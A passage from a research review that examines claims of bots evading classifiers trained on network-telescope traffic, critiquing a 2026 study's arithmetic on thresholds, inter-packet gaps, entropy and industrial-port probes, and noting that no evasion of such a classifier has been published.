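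The unit of classification matters more, because telescope classifiers usually label a sender from a day or more of its traffic, so altering one flow would barely count. Systems that use a table with one row per sender, such as the port-share baseline and the autoencoder with 12 kinds of feature, are the most similar to the detectors in these experiments. i-DarkVec has no such table, and a single attacker does not control all the other senders that shape the attacker's vector. The experiments on flow statistics therefore provide little evidence for or against i-DarkVec's robustness.

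The requirement that an attack must keep working should also apply at telescopes. A bot that spreads through Telnet has to contact Telnet ports wherever it scans, so features that describe what a sender is looking for should be harder to disguise than features such as packet timing. The telescope studies did not measure this, and the flow studies include little about scanning. Raj and colleagues come closest, but their accounts conflict. Their introduction reports that F1 for scans fell by up to 78%, while their results section describes the decline for that category as moderate.

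An attacker testing evasions against a telescope's classifier would get no direct feedback, because a telescope never replies. A transfer attack needs no feedback, but it needs a good substitute for the defender's model. Debicha and colleagues gave their attacker half of the defender's dataset, whereas an attacker with a separate telescope would see only some of the same senders.

Telescope classifiers may be more exposed to poisoning than general detectors. According to *SoK*, outsiders can rarely poison an intrusion detector because its developers usually train it in a secure environment on traffic they have checked. i-DarkVec updates itself every day on whatever reaches the telescope, so a sender that changes its behaviour also changes the next day's training data. The experiments in this section treat evasion and poisoning separately, which may not be possible for a system like this.

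## Claims of evasion in traffic recorded by a telescope

In the attacks described so far, researchers altered the data themselves. In May 2026, Carbajal and colleagues reported that bots already evade detection in real traffic, but the recordings they used, from the Merit telescope, contain no good evidence of evasion. They concluded that 97.47% of "modern bot traffic" gets past a standard detector, and that a more sensitive setting would flag 68.10% of normal traffic. The recordings do show that unsolicited traffic changed between 2021 and 2025.

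### Forty minutes from each year

Carbajal and colleagues sampled 2 million packets at each of four fixed hours on the 15th of every month, for a total of 48 samples and 96 million packets per year. This telescope receives 2 million packets in about 50 seconds, so the samples cover roughly 40 minutes of traffic per year. The packets per sender and the country shares in the table are calculated from the published counts.

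| | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Recording time | 42.4 minutes | 36.4 minutes |
| Average packets per second | 37,700 | 43,901 |
| Senders | 1,263,320 | 560,907 |
| Packets per sender | 76 | 171 |
| Share of packets from Russia | 28.9% | 3.4% |
| Share of packets from the United States | 18.9% | 33.5% |
| Share of packets to 17 industrial ports | 0.82% | 1.51% |

The study labels all 2021 traffic as the normal baseline and all 2025 traffic as bot traffic. Both labels are wrong. All of the traffic is unsolicited, so the 2021 recordings contain plenty of bot traffic, and the 2025 recordings also include research scanners and replies from the victims of forged packets. A perfect bot detector would therefore raise alarms in both years.

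### A detector that only counts packets

The simulated detector counts all the packets that reach the telescope each second and raises an alarm if the count is more than three standard deviations above the 2021 average. It has no trained classifier. Carbajal and colleagues calculated a threshold of 57,102 packets per second. With an average of 37,700, the standard deviation must have been about 6,470.

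Traffic in 2025 was 16% heavier on average, which is less than one standard deviation. Ismail and colleagues, who processed the telescope's whole archive, found that volume varies from year to year, so a difference of this size is not unusual. The detector reacts only to a rise of three standard deviations, so it raised alarms in only about 55 of the 2,187 seconds recorded, or 2.53%. The other 97.47% is the reported evasion rate. It appears to be the share of seconds in which total traffic stayed below a limit, and it does not measure how many bots escaped notice.

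The 2021 traffic would have "evaded" this detector at an even higher rate. If the per-second counts are normally distributed, about 99.9% of those from 2021 fall below the threshold, which was chosen to have that effect.

The 68.10% results from a low threshold. Carbajal and colleagues lowered it to 34,928, below the 2021 average, to get an alarm in 90% of the seconds from 2025. Any threshold below the average will flag most of a roughly symmetrical baseline. A normal distribution with the 2021 average and standard deviation would have 67% of seconds above this threshold.

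The same arithmetic can test the claim that bots smoothed out the traffic. If 2.53% of the 2025 counts were above 57,102 and 90% were above 34,928, their standard deviation was between about 6,750 and 7,000. This is slightly higher than in 2021 but slightly lower as a share of the average (about 16% instead of 17%), so total traffic fluctuated about as much in both years. The distributions also overlap so much that even the best single threshold would have assigned only about two-thirds of the seconds to the right year.

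Carbajal and colleagues conclude that this kind of detection cannot protect industrial networks, but the detector they simulated would be an odd choice for a factory. The 2025 traffic, averaged over the telescope's 475,648 addresses, comes to about 24 packets a second for a network with 256 addresses. The factory's own machines would probably send far more than that to one another. The study did not test a rule like Zeek's, which counts how many addresses each source tries and so does not depend on total volume.

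### Gaps of 1 to 100 milliseconds

Carbajal and colleagues' evidence for deliberate evasion is a peak in the gaps between packets at 1 to 100 milliseconds in the 2025 data. They interpret these gaps as delays that bots insert to keep their volume low. They describe these as gaps between consecutive packets and do not mention sorting the packets by sender first. Without that sorting, a gap could be between packets from two different senders and would not show how long either one waited.

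The whole stream averages 43,901 packets a second, or one every 0.023 milliseconds, so gaps of a millisecond or more must be rare. The 2025 recordings last 2,187 seconds in total and can contain at most 2.19 million such gaps, or 2.3% of all the gaps between the 96 million packets. If the senders act independently, there should be practically none. A pause of several milliseconds in the whole stream is likelier to come from an interruption in the recording than from 560,907 senders coordinating to stop at once. Ismail and colleagues mention surges that overwhelmed the recording system as one reason for gaps in the telescope's archive.

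If the study did sort the packets by sender, gaps of this length are easy to explain without deliberate delay. The telescope holds about one in 9,000 IPv4 addresses, so a scanner that sends r packets a second to random addresses reaches it every 9,000/r seconds on average. According to Durumeric and colleagues, the scanning program ZMap can send at most 1.488 million packets a second over a one-gigabit connection. At that speed the average gap at the telescope would be 6 milliseconds, and about 85% of the gaps would fall between 1 and 100 milliseconds. A scanner sending 1,000 packets a second would leave average gaps of 9 seconds. For scanners that pick targets at random, the peak therefore points to machines working at full speed, the opposite of what the paper concludes.

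Carbajal and colleagues found signs that some scanners on certain industrial ports go through addresses in order. The telescope records every packet from such a scanner while it is passing through the telescope's addresses, so a gap of 1 to 100 milliseconds between packets corresponds to a true rate of 10 to 1,000 packets a second. Some operators may choose such a rate to avoid attention, while others may just have a slow device or want to spare the networks they scan.

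### Fewer senders but higher entropy

Carbajal and colleagues also report that the Shannon entropy of the source addresses rose, which they take as confirmation that the scans came from a wider group of hijacked machines. But by their own count, the number of senders fell by 56%. The 2025 recordings are 14% shorter, which explains only a small part of the drop.

Both figures can be correct, because entropy measures how evenly packets are distributed as well as how many senders there are. It is

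H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is sender i's share of all packets. If one of eight senders sends 93% of the packets and the other seven send 1% each, H is 0.56 bits. With only four senders that send 25% each, H is 2 bits.

Entropy rose while the number of senders fell, so the traffic became more evenly spread among senders, possibly because some very busy ones had disappeared. Packets from Russian addresses fell from 27.7 million to 3.2 million, and if a few machines had sent most of them, the loss of those machines could explain the change. Ismail and colleagues found that a few senders still dominated the same telescope's traffic in January 2025.

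The average sender also sent more than twice as many packets to the telescope as in 2021, which is hard to reconcile with a large number of bots each limiting how much it sends.

### Whether AI was involved

The paper's title refers to "AI-assisted" bot traffic, but the study did not measure AI assistance. Its inputs were times, addresses, ports and protocols, which do not show whether a person, a simple script or an AI system chose the targets. Carbajal and colleagues also had no recordings of scanners known to use AI with which to compare the traffic. In one passage they say only that the patterns are consistent with "potentially AI assisted" tools, but elsewhere they write of "the AI-assisted botnet" as if its use of AI were established. They also cite an industry estimate that bots account for over 51% of web traffic, but that figure covers visits to websites rather than telescope traffic.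 AI tools may well have sent some of the 2025 packets, but this dataset can't show which.

ZMap, a scanning tool that dates from 2013, explains much of the automation. Durumeric and colleagues attributed 35.4% of the TCP scan packets at the same telescope in the first quarter of 2024 to it. Most ZMap traffic came from security companies and cloud providers. The largest source was Google's cloud, mainly because the security company Palo Alto Networks used that cloud to look for its customers' exposed systems. Attackers use ZMap too, and variants of the Mirai and Medusa botnets adopted it between 2021 and 2023.

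ZMap accounted for 66% of scan packets from the United States but less than 0.5% of those from Russia. Growth in commercial scanning could therefore explain part of the shift from Russian to American sources between 2021 and 2025. This would be difficult to confirm from the 2025 recordings, because in early 2024 ZMap's developers removed the fixed mark that had identified its packets by default. Durumeric and colleagues do not describe the change as an attempt to hide.

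### Probes of industrial ports

The rise in probes of industrial ports has better support. Packets to the 17 ports that the study counts as industrial increased from 782,953 to 1,446,160, and their rate more than doubled, from about 307 a second to about 661 a second in 2025.

It is less clear that the extra packets were aimed at industrial equipment. Port 2222 accounts for more than 339,000 of the 663,207 additional packets. Carbajal and colleagues list it as an alternative port for EtherNet/IP, a protocol for factory equipment. But it is also a common alternative port for SSH, the remote-login protocol, and Izhikevich and colleagues' honeypots recorded SSH logins there. Telescope data cannot show which protocol a scanner was targeting. Without the growth on port 2222, the industrial share would have risen to 1.15% instead of 1.51%.

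The busiest of the 17 ports in 2021 was the one used by SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, including office routers and printers. So even the baseline figure includes many probes with no particular connection to industry.

The sampling adds uncertainty. An extra 339,000 packets would fill only a sixth of one sample, so a single large scan running at one of the 48 sampled moments could have produced half of the increase. Carbajal and colleagues say that industrial scanning tends to come in bursts. Counts for each sample would show whether the rise lasted all year.

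They also compare the 1.51% with the 0.026% that 17 ports would receive if scanners chose ports at random. This exaggerates the interest in industry, because scanners prefer well-known ports of all kinds. Even the 2021 share was 31 times the random figure.

### Scanners that never reach the telescope

There is stronger evidence that some attackers escape a telescope by not contacting it. In July 2021, Izhikevich and colleagues compared the addresses that probed 440 cloud honeypots with those that probed the Merit telescope on the same port. Only 13% of the addresses that probed port 22 (SSH) in the cloud also probed it at the telescope, compared with 91% for Telnet.

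Chance cannot explain the low figure for SSH. The telescope had about 1,000 times as many addresses as the honeypots, so a scanner that picked targets at random and found a honeypot would almost certainly have hit the telescope too. Among senders that tried to break in, the overlap was even smaller for SSH, at 7.5%, but it was 94% for Telnet. Izhikevich and colleagues found the same general pattern when they repeated the comparison with data from 2020 and 2022.

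The conclusion that these scanners avoid telescopes suggests intent. Some probably do avoid them deliberately, but a scanner that works through the address ranges of cloud companies would also miss the telescope, even if its operator had never heard of it. Keeping a sensor's addresses unpublished does not fully protect it, since *Mapping Internet Sensors with Probe Response Attacks* (Bethencourt, Franklin and Vernon, 2005) showed that outsiders can infer where sensors are.

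Either way, this is avoidance, not evasion of a classifier. Training data from the Merit telescope would include few examples of the attackers who try SSH logins in the cloud, but good examples of Telnet bots.

### No published evasion of a telescope-trained classifier

As of December 2026, no published study appears to show anyone evading a classifier trained on telescope traffic, either in an experiment or in live traffic. The closest published result is in *Adversarial RL for Port-Scan Evasion* (2026). Port-scan detectors running on a Raspberry Pi caught 91.1% to 99.8% of ordinary scans, but adapted scans evaded two of them in up to 92.9% and 98.1% of cases.

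Researchers who train models on telescope data have tested things other than evasion. Presberger and colleagues, for example, measured whether their model grouped scanners correctly, using senders that had no known reason to deceive it. They also cite earlier work on scan detectors designed to resist evasion, but describe those traditional methods as relying largely on hand-made features and fixed assumptions about how scanners behave.

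Scanners try to stay inconspicuous. Kempen and colleagues cite a 2011 scan in which a botnet used about 3 million addresses to cover the entire IPv4 internet in a coordinated and unusually covert way. Researchers still discovered it in telescope data. The scan is evidence of stealth, but not of evading a trained classifier, because none was involved.

Classifiers also miss senders that may not be hiding. i-DarkVec, for example, missed most of the machines of the scanning project Stretchoid, which scan at irregular times. The result would look the same whether Stretchoid wanted to confuse such systems or had no reason to scan on a schedule. To demonstrate evasion in live traffic, researchers would need to know that the classifier had recognised a sender and that the sender then changed its behaviour to escape detection.

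The lack of published evasions is weak evidence that these classifiers are robust, because hardly anyone seems to have tried to evade them. Access to data is one obstacle. The San Diego recordings that Presberger and colleagues used contain real source addresses, so CAIDA releases them only on request.

Carbajal and colleagues plan to train machine-learning models on the time between packets to recognise bots that pace themselves. If the peak between 1 and 100 milliseconds comes from fast scanners or interruptions in the recording, the models would learn to detect those instead.
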